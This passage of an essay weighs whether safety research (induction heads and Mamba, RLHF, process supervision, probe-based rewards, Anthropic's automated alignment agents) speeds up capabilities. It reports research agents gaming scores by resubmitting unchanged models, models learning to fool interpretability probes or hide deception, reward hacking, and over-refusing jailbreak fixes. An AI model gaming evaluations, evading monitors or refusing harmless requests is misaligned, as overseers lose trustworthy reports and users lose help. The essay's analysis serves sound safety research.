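H3's more important legacy is probably *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). Earlier state space models processed every token with the same fixed matrices. Mamba computes some of those matrices from the current token, so the model can store one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao motivate this change with two toy tasks, including the induction head task, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues. They also built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's design with a standard Transformer component. They report that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched Transformers twice its size.

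Mamba might well have been developed even if induction heads had never been discovered. Gu and Dao call its selection mechanism "quite natural" and connect it to the gates of older recurrent networks. They say earlier work had tried special cases of it, and the real obstacle was making it run efficiently. The mechanism also resembles induction heads only loosely. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than a Transformer before induction appears.

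After Mamba, the link to Anthropic's paper is weaker and consists mostly of the recall test. DeltaNet, from 2021, a year before Anthropic's paper, uses a rule for correcting what the model has already stored under a key. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gives a way to process a text's tokens in parallel during training, and tests it on multi-query associative recall and on a suite called Mechanistic Architecture Design. Researchers then combined the rule with Mamba's successor to make Gated DeltaNet, and the Kimi Team published a further variant, Kimi Linear, in 2025. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) cites both and proposes another change to the rule.

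The family now includes a 48-billion-parameter version of Kimi Linear, which uses its delta-rule layer in 20 of 27 layers. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), which studies that model, still includes a two-layer associative recall test. Scores on the test can vary widely between runs. At one training setting, a design averaged 25%, but one of its runs reached 74%.

Kimi Linear, a fairly large hybrid from 2025, descends from H3, and designers still use a harder version of the H3 team's puzzle. That doesn't show that Kimi Linear's designers needed to know about induction heads, and the harder puzzle came from studying errors. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest closed models use any of this.

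This case is also easy to overcount, because the five papers that cite or build on the induction-heads work have overlapping authors. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote H3, Hyena, Zoology and BASED, and Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. The papers are closer to one research programme that found a productive test and kept improving it than to five independent discoveries that interpretability is useful for capabilities.

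### Other cases from Potts's list

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, cites H3 as a success for interpretability, while safety researchers cite it as a warning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he responds to critics who say that interpretability never improves anything. He names H3 and BASED as architectures that benefited from the discovery of induction heads, and adds several cases unrelated to state space models.

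The oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image activated a feature in a neural network. They applied it to the leading image classifier of the day and saw that its early layers were losing detail. They made the filters in the first layer smaller, moved them across the image in shorter steps, and got a better classifier. The analysis clearly guided the change. But engineers also adjust filter size by trial and error, so someone would probably have found the improvement before long.

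Register tokens are a better candidate. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. Researchers noticed that trained models were using some patches of plain background to store information about the whole image, which corrupted the models' record of those patches. They fixed this by adding a few blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use instead. A designer who hadn't seen the problem would have had much less reason to try this.

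Attention sinks are a similar oddity in language models. Many attention heads put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, even when it means nothing. A head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. A developer who deletes old tokens to save memory can therefore break the model by deleting the first one. Potts says that long study of attention, including these sinks, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", though he doesn't separate what each study contributed.

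His last example is positional encodings, which give a Transformer the position of each token in the text. The original scheme assigned each position a fixed marker. According to Potts, researchers identified the limits of this scheme and studied Transformers and their learned representations to find replacements, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. If he is right, this is by far the biggest gain on his list, since nearly every user of a modern chatbot benefits from it. Its link to interpretability is also the vaguest, because designers could have learned much of what they needed just by watching models fail on long texts.

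| Case | Did analysis come first? | Do the designers credit it? | Did the gain need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes | Yes | Unclear; the recall task is older |
| Hyena | Yes | Yes, among other things | Unclear; H3 had already supplied the approach |
| Mamba | Yes | Yes, as motivation | Doubtful; older networks had similar gates |
| BASED | Yes | Yes, mainly the earlier recall work | Probably, but that work studied errors, not internals |
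| 2013 image classifier | Yes | Yes; the same people did both | Probably only to get it sooner |
| Register tokens | Yes | Yes; the same people did both | Probably |
| Attention sinks | Yes, in Potts's account | Varies by improvement | Plausible for memory-saving methods |
| Positional encodings | Partly | Depends on the scheme | Doubtful on a narrow definition |

Cases in which the same people did the analysis and made the improvement are less relevant to what safety researchers should publish, because no capabilities team was using someone else's safety work. Zeiler and Fergus wanted a better classifier, and the researchers who found register tokens wanted better vision models. Induction heads are the clearest case of safety work being used to improve capabilities. Anthropic published the finding for safety reasons, and other people used it to build faster models.

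### Have any of the gains lasted?

One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. He wrote that people had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as he knew, none had produced a real advance in capabilities, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling". He attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight.

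H3's record supports his view, since within about 15 months researchers in its authors' circle had tested it and found it well behind newer designs. The forum post also included a prediction that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. That looks right for H3 and Hyena, but less certain for the wider family, given how much larger the hybrids have become.

Potts argues that the Bitter Lesson does not count against interpretability, because the lesson is about hand-built, specialised designs. A researcher can use interpretability to find out what stops a simple design from scaling. His example is positional encodings, which also came up in the forum discussion. When someone asked which added structures besides attention had survived the Bitter Lesson, the answer was residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer), layer normalization (a way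 to keep activations in a stable range), and better positional encodings.

Both sides agree that better positional encodings lasted, but they disagree about whether interpretability deserves the credit. Potts counts as interpretability the "free-form, ad hoc analyses" done by the people building the models, including those that rely on intuition and rough experiments. By that definition interpretability has made AI more capable, because nobody improves a complicated system without trying to work out what it is doing. But the definition is too broad to settle much, since capability researchers do this kind of analysis every day for their own reasons and would continue if every safety researcher stopped publishing. Under the narrower definition, which covers only deliberate work on the computations inside a network, there are few published examples, and H3 and its relatives make up a large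 part of them.

The thin record of capability gains is less reassuring than it sounds because, as another commenter pointed out, interpretability has led to "just as few improvements to model alignment". His one example of a new alignment method was activation additions, which steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Others suggested a couple more, including a technique for editing facts stored in a model. Potts is an enthusiast for the field, but in August 2025 he had no safety success to cite either. He notes that when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

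If the tools were too weak to help much with anything, the lack of lasting capability gains is little evidence of what stronger tools would do. The commenter who invoked the Bitter Lesson partly concedes this. He wrote that each case provides little information because so few capability advances of any kind last, and that a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

Some arithmetic shows how little a short record can prove. Suppose interpretability had inspired eight separate attempts to improve models and none had lasted. If the true chance of success were 31% per attempt, a run of eight failures would still happen about one time in twenty:

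$$(1 - 0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$$

A 31% chance of a lasting advance would be very large. The record is also weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be, because so many of the attempts came from one group.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shifts the balance a little towards "yes", though it comes from work on training rather than architecture. In August 2025, Potts was still naming H3 and BASED among his recent examples, and he urged the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models. The following year, the Qwen team used sparse autoencoder features in training against repetition and compared the results with a control, which the evidence about H3 had lacked. Maths scores rose much more with the features than without them. The gain was narrow, but a company that builds models had used interpretability tools directly in training, and the comparison suggests that this gain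 depended on them.

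## Do methods for aligning models also make them more capable?

Alignment training changes the model itself, so any capability gain comes with the method, whereas interpretability research makes a model more capable only if someone later builds on it. In the best-known cases of alignment training, the researchers reported the capability gain and welcomed it.

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Companies are under pressure to deploy the most capable model they have, so they may ignore a method with a high tax. Alignment researchers therefore want the tax to be low, or even negative, meaning the safer method also performs better. But a method with a negative tax is by definition a capability advance, and even a company that didn't care about safety would adopt it.

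### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of internet text, not to do what a user asks. In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, as if it were continuing a list of writing exercises.

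About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. If $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, training reduces this loss:

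$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. With enough of this training, a model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting:

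$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi^{RL}$, with its probability under the model trained only by imitation, $\pi^{SFT}$. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty.

Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

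Both models are long obsolete. The comparison measured which answers contractors preferred on prompts from OpenAI's customers, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. It doesn't show that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems. RLHF at first made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. The team removed much of this loss by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

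The safety results were mixed. When the answer was supposed to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21%, against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic ones when asked to be toxic. The team had prioritized helpfulness during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. Much of InstructGPT's improvement was in obedience, which makes a model safer only if the user means well but makes it easier to sell regardless. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, which would also be a reason for a team focused only on capabilities to do this work.

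### Was RLHF research worth it?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 weren't interested in these deeper problems, because they thought human judgments were too expensive for the approach to be practical. A working version would address that doubt and provide the tools for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

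One objection to RLHF is that it makes AI more useful and profitable, which speeds up work on dangerous capabilities. Christiano replies that other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that imitation worked nearly as well in the meantime. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. Progress held back this way may also return as a sudden jump when people discover what the models could already do. In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

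Oliver, the main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to use RLHF, because no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

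Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but probably agreed with it once Oliver explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Nobody can check these numbers, but even Oliver, the critic, estimated a delay of only a few months.

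Oliver and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. The InstructGPT results slightly favour Oliver, since contractors preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only baseline 73% of the time. Christiano pointed instead to two later OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated model outputs and the other trained with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, the difference between them was real but modest.

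Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, looked at the time like a natural experiment in releasing a model without RLHF. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF to train it, and it misbehaved badly enough for Oliver to call it "economically unviable". One commenter thought that Microsoft had instead trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely based on the bad ones. If that is right, RLHF made ChatGPT fit to sell by preventing bad answers, which is also the part of RLHF that looks most like safety work.

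Christiano claims that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the work would then have been neutral, because its benefits would have arrived anyway too. The reply was that doing things sooner matters. But this applies to the costs as well, so the net effect depends on what alignment researchers did with the extra time. Christiano concedes that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3 either, so researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the interim on methods that worked at smaller scale. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, and it seems stronger than any argument based on ChatGPT's valuation.

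### Rewarding each step

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A developer who rewards a model only for correct final answers will also reward invalid reasoning like this. Process supervision is meant to prevent that by judging every step.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* gives the standard definitions.

 

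An outcome reward model, in that 2024 paper's notation, reads a question $q$ and a whole solution $x$ and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step $x_t$ is correct, given the question and the steps before it:

$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared reward models trained on feedback about final answers with reward models trained on feedback about each step. They calculated the step-trained model's score for a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a single step rated as probably wrong makes the whole score low. For example, five steps at 0.98 and one at 0.1 give a score of about 0.09.

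Human labellers marked each step of a model's solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because those reveal the most about where it fails. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The final dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

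Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose among many generated solutions to each problem. With process supervision, the chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On fresh questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and maths competition exams, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer 61.3%. The two large reward models had different training data, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision varied, and process supervision again did better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on primary-school maths, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that study using less process supervision.

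"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. It argued that process supervision rewards reasoning people have endorsed, so the reasoning should be easier to follow and the model has less reason to exploit a flawed measure of success. The study measured how well a reward model picks correct answers. It never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it couldn't show whether that model's reasoning became more honest or easier to read. The results are decent evidence that the tax is negative, at least in maths, but the study didn't test the alignment benefit.

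OpenAI released PRM800K hoping to encourage alignment research. The follow-up work that *LeanPRM* (2026) describes mostly tries to get step labels for mathematics without paying human labelers. Math-Shepherd, from the same year as PRM800K, has a model finish a partial solution many times and rates the latest step by how often the final answer is correct. Later methods use tree search or, in *LeanPRM*, the formal proof checker Lean.

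The safety argument depended on people endorsing the steps, but a label from Math-Shepherd records only that a step tends to lead to the right answer. With these labels, the method is still useful for maths but loses much of its connection to human judgment.

It is much less clear whether any of this shaped commercial reasoning models. The research papers don't establish that OpenAI used process supervision to train its first reasoning model, o1, or any model since. There are also reasons to think developers moved away from it. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in the standard maths datasets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a process reward model is still a learned judge, which another model can learn to exploit, whereas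 a program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) credits much of the recent success of language models to reinforcement learning, particularly in maths and coding, where answers are easy to check. This kind of training is outcome supervision, which OpenAI's safety argument warned about.

### Goodfire's intentional design

There is no easy way to check most of what people want from a model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposes getting the missing training signal from inside the model. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each piece of data, and then choose what it keeps.

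His example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts produces a model that is better at maths and always talks like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire compares the training signal with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x_t)$ is how strongly the feature is active at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which describes how changing the activations at that token would affect the training loss. The average over all $T$ tokens estimates how relevant the text is to that feature. A person, or another model following a written set of principles, can then decide to keep the maths features and remove the pirate ones.

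Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire says that other algorithms can keep the model from learning it, as long as they avoid "fighting backprop", which means pushing directly against what the data rewards. In the essay, Goodfire advertises both better alignment and a capability gain, which is more efficient learning from written feedback. McGrath argues that the same approach enables both.

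In the first demonstration, Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check Gemma's factual claims using web search, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict Gemini's verdicts. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning combines these scores with ratings for legibility and substance.

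The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The company's summary, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, breaks this down:

| Source of the reduction | Size |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10% |
| Inserted corrections and retractions prevent later errors | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions fix the claims they address | 12.5% |

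Only the 10% reduction comes from a change in what the model writes without help. The full reduction also depends on generating 32 possible corrections each time and using the probes to pick the best. With the same monitor and inserted corrections but without the reinforcement learning, Gemma gets a reduction of roughly 31%, about half of the full figure.

The method's low cost matters more for capabilities. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. Prasad and colleagues present hallucinations as one case of a general problem, open-ended tasks that no program can check. If probes can supply a cheap reward for other such tasks, the method would extend reinforcement learning to areas where it is now slow or expensive. Developers would value that far more than a modest improvement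 in Gemma's truthfulness.

### Training against the inspection tool

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep interpretability as an independent test, so that they can look inside a trained model and check whether it is lying or scheming. If the developer has rewarded the model for looking good to an interpretability tool, a clean result may mean only that the model has learned to hide the problem.

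Goodfire's main defence against the model learning to fool the reward probes is to run them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the trained model's text. The trained model's own activations don't affect the reward, so changing them to fool the probes wouldn't increase it. After training, the probes still worked on the new model's activations, though Goodfire calls this "only a first data point".

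This closes one route, but the model can still learn to write false claims that the frozen copy classifies as true, just as a model trained with RLHF can learn to write answers that its reward model scores too highly. A participant in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) observed that a reward model is more or less a probe on a network's final layer, and that years of using reward models don't seem to have ruined interpretability.

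A student project at Stanford got a worse result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added it to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. In their subtitle, they attribute this to the design of the reinforcement learning, which fits with Goodfire's success using a different design. The result also means developers can't assume that an accurate probe is safe to train on.

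*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the taboo against training on internals is premature. All training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and nobody has shown that internals are a worse stand-in than behaviour. Some goals may even be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. The post raises more concern about repeatedly retraining the probe that reads the internals during training, which could produce a model that no probe can read. It adds that interpretability is still unproven as a test, so there may be less to lose than critics assume.

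In the best reply in the comments, the commenter expects companies to use a technique if it fixes a visible problem and nobody has shown that it hides anything. The author had been reassured by how hard it would be to add such methods to a frontier company's training system. Another commenter estimated that he could do it in a few days at most, and the author conceded that the simplest version would be only "fairly annoying".

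McGrath suggests using interpretability tools that need few resources for training and different, more resource-intensive ones for testing. This would help, but he admits that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things, so if one tool fails on a model, others may too. On present evidence, this research is worth doing, because otherwise nobody will find out which designs break which tools. There is much less reason to train a frontier model this way until someone shows that an independent test still works afterwards.

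The defence's author also guesses that training on internals purely for capabilities, for example to write tidier code, would damage later audits much less than training on them to make a model safe. This complicates any rule about dual-use work. A model that has learned to hide clumsy code from a probe is a nuisance, but a safety method could teach a model to hide deception, which is dangerous.

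### Which methods could have been released for safety alone?

RLHF couldn't have been published without advancing capabilities. When asked for a story about a frog, InstructGPT wrote one instead of listing more prompts, which made it both better aligned with the user and more useful. Developers can also use RLHF to make a model refuse harmful requests, which is closer to pure safety, but they use the same reward model and training loop, so publishing a way to train refusals also gives others a way to train helpfulness.

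Process supervision is a similar case, because a reward model that detects wrong steps can also be used to select better answers. OpenAI could have published the result without releasing its dataset of step labels. That would probably have delayed other developers only briefly, since Math-Shepherd produced step labels without human annotators in the same year.

Goodfire's probes come closest to being separable from capability gains, because a probe that only flags false claims doesn't change the model's weights. But for hallucinations, even the monitor improves the product, as it did with the untrained Gemma. The commercial benefit depends largely on which fault the probe detects. Customers notice false claims and will pay for a model that makes fewer, but they are unlikely to notice whether a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. A monitor for that behavior could therefore be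 released with little commercial benefit to anyone, at least until a developer uses it as a reward in training.

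## Can automated alignment research be released without releasing automated AI research?

People designed RLHF, process supervision and Goodfire's probes. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents designed training methods, and it also released the software that ran the agents. The methods they found are fairly specific to alignment, but the software isn't, because its agents will try to raise almost any score a user gives them.

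*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten alignment failures in small open-weights models: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

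### How the agents worked

Each run dealt with one failure in one model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing described the failure, named the benchmarks that would measure it, gave the model's current scores and set out the rules, but it contained no test questions.

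In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before training anything. The system froze this text so the agent couldn't adjust its reasoning to fit the result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained on a stronger model's outputs. If the monitor approved the method, the model trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the model, and the result and code went to a forum where the other agents could build on them.

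Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the model's score before training and $s_b$ is its score afterwards. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method has to help on every benchmark to score above zero.

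The evaluator also ran three capability tests: MMLU (college-level knowledge), GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval (instruction following). It disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse on at least one of them.

### What they achieved

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods did better in almost all of the Petri audits, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

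The automated researchers' methods made models worse at following instructions, a form of alignment tax. IFEval scores fell for all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The capability check missed these drops because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner concluded in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, that the methods preserved general capabilities. They later changed this to "largely preserving" and removed "Reliably" from the title. The tax is mildly reassuring for publication, since a capabilities team is unlikely to want a method that makes a model worse at following instructions.

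The comparison with human researchers was not on equal terms. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents got a score after every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

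### What Anthropic released

Anthropic says it open-sourced the harness (the software that gives the agents their instructions, tools and scores) so others can build on it and align their own models. The paper links to a public repository of code and benchmarks. Its appendices include excerpts from a briefing, the exact instruction for agents that start from a human idea, and write-ups of the best human and agent methods for deception.

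Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention releasing the agents' transcripts, and the paper quotes only a few lines from them. Other researchers could use the transcripts to learn how research agents cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

Outsiders also can't repeat the test that matters most for frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model somewhat stronger than Sonnet 5 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Checking that figure would require the early model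 and the details of the procedure, which outsiders don't have.

Anthropic did not say why it left these things out, but the most likely reason is again that Claude is its product. It also did not discuss the risk of releasing the harness. Chen and colleagues describe three ways automated alignment could fail, but none involves someone using the software to improve capabilities.

Anthropic had been more selective about what it released in 2025. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* came with an open-source replication of one agent but only "materials" for the others. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) open-sourced a whole agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures. The following month, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) published code for agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

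### Replacing the score

The scoring formula doesn't refer to alignment. A method that raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, and the leaderboard would rank it the same as a method that raises the model's school maths score from 60% to 70%.

The evaluator already runs capability tests on every submission. The released design uses them as a minimum standard, but a user could make higher scores on them the goal, which would take less work than adding such tests from scratch.

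| Part | For deception | For school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Stop the model from stating things it knows are false | Make the model solve more problems |
| Literature survey | Papers on honesty | Papers on training for maths |
| Score | Honesty benchmarks | Maths benchmarks |
| Minimum standard | No clear loss of capability | Whatever the developer cares about, or nothing |
| Research agents, experiment runner, forum, leaderboard | As released | No change |
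| Cheating monitor | As released | Little or no change |

The division is visible in A3's settings file, which has an entry for the failure with a name, a plain-English description and an example of the unsafe behaviour.

The general parts may account for much of the performance. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from the sycophancy task, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In runs without internet access, removing the literature survey lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%. But they ran each version only once, and scores from repeated runs can differ by more than these drops.

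The same loop might work less well for improving capabilities. Chen and colleagues avoided benchmarks on which a model scored near zero, because such a model may lack the ability. About three-quarters of the methods trained the model partly on its own outputs, and a model that never solves a problem has no correct solution of its own to learn from. A developer could avoid this problem by dropping the rule against learning from stronger models.

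Automated research systems that work on capabilities already exist. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to score higher on question-answering tests. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code for a small transformer to reduce its loss or make training more efficient. The paper groups Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents with Autoresearch, reasonably, since the two differ mainly in what they score.

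The winning deception method is an example of work that is specific to alignment. The agent wrote prompts that were identical except for a planted statement, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. It trained the model to correct the false statements, and to accept the true ones so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. Anthropic can publish a method like this without advancing capabilities much.

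### When a test becomes training material

An automatically graded test suite consists of tasks and a program that scores the answers. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. So if an evaluator publishes a suite that tests whether models can do dangerous research, a developer can use it to train a model to do that research.

Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility for AI research itself, arguing that a verifier that reliably judged research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI reviewer in their experiment rejected every draft. Human experts also rejected the final papers, so it is unknown whether the AI reviewer could recognize a good one.

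Training on a test also makes it a worse test. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks the team hadn't optimized for, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0%. On jailbreaks, the methods that scored highest on a single benchmark often just made the model refuse more. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

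Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep some tasks private. Chen and colleagues scored the agents on private subsets of the benchmarks and stored the held-out data under a user account that the agents couldn't read. Kirgis and colleagues chose research questions from unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. They released their logs for one of the two papers but not for the other, which its human authors haven't yet made public. Both teams withheld material to keep the test valid or protect unpublished work, not to avoid helping developers.

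Kirgis and colleagues ran into a restriction that comes closer to that second aim. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research and development. However, this was a developer restricting its model rather than an evaluator withholding a test.

Avoiding helping developers improve their models requires more secrecy than keeping a test valid. To keep a test valid, an evaluator has to hide the questions and answers, but can describe the test in detail and publish all of it once it is no longer in use. To avoid helping developers, the evaluator also has to hide the grader and limit how often anyone can get a score. Anthropic's agents never saw a test question, yet they improved steadily because the evaluator scored every attempt. A company with unlimited access to a private scoring service could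 improve its models in the same way.

### Research without a score

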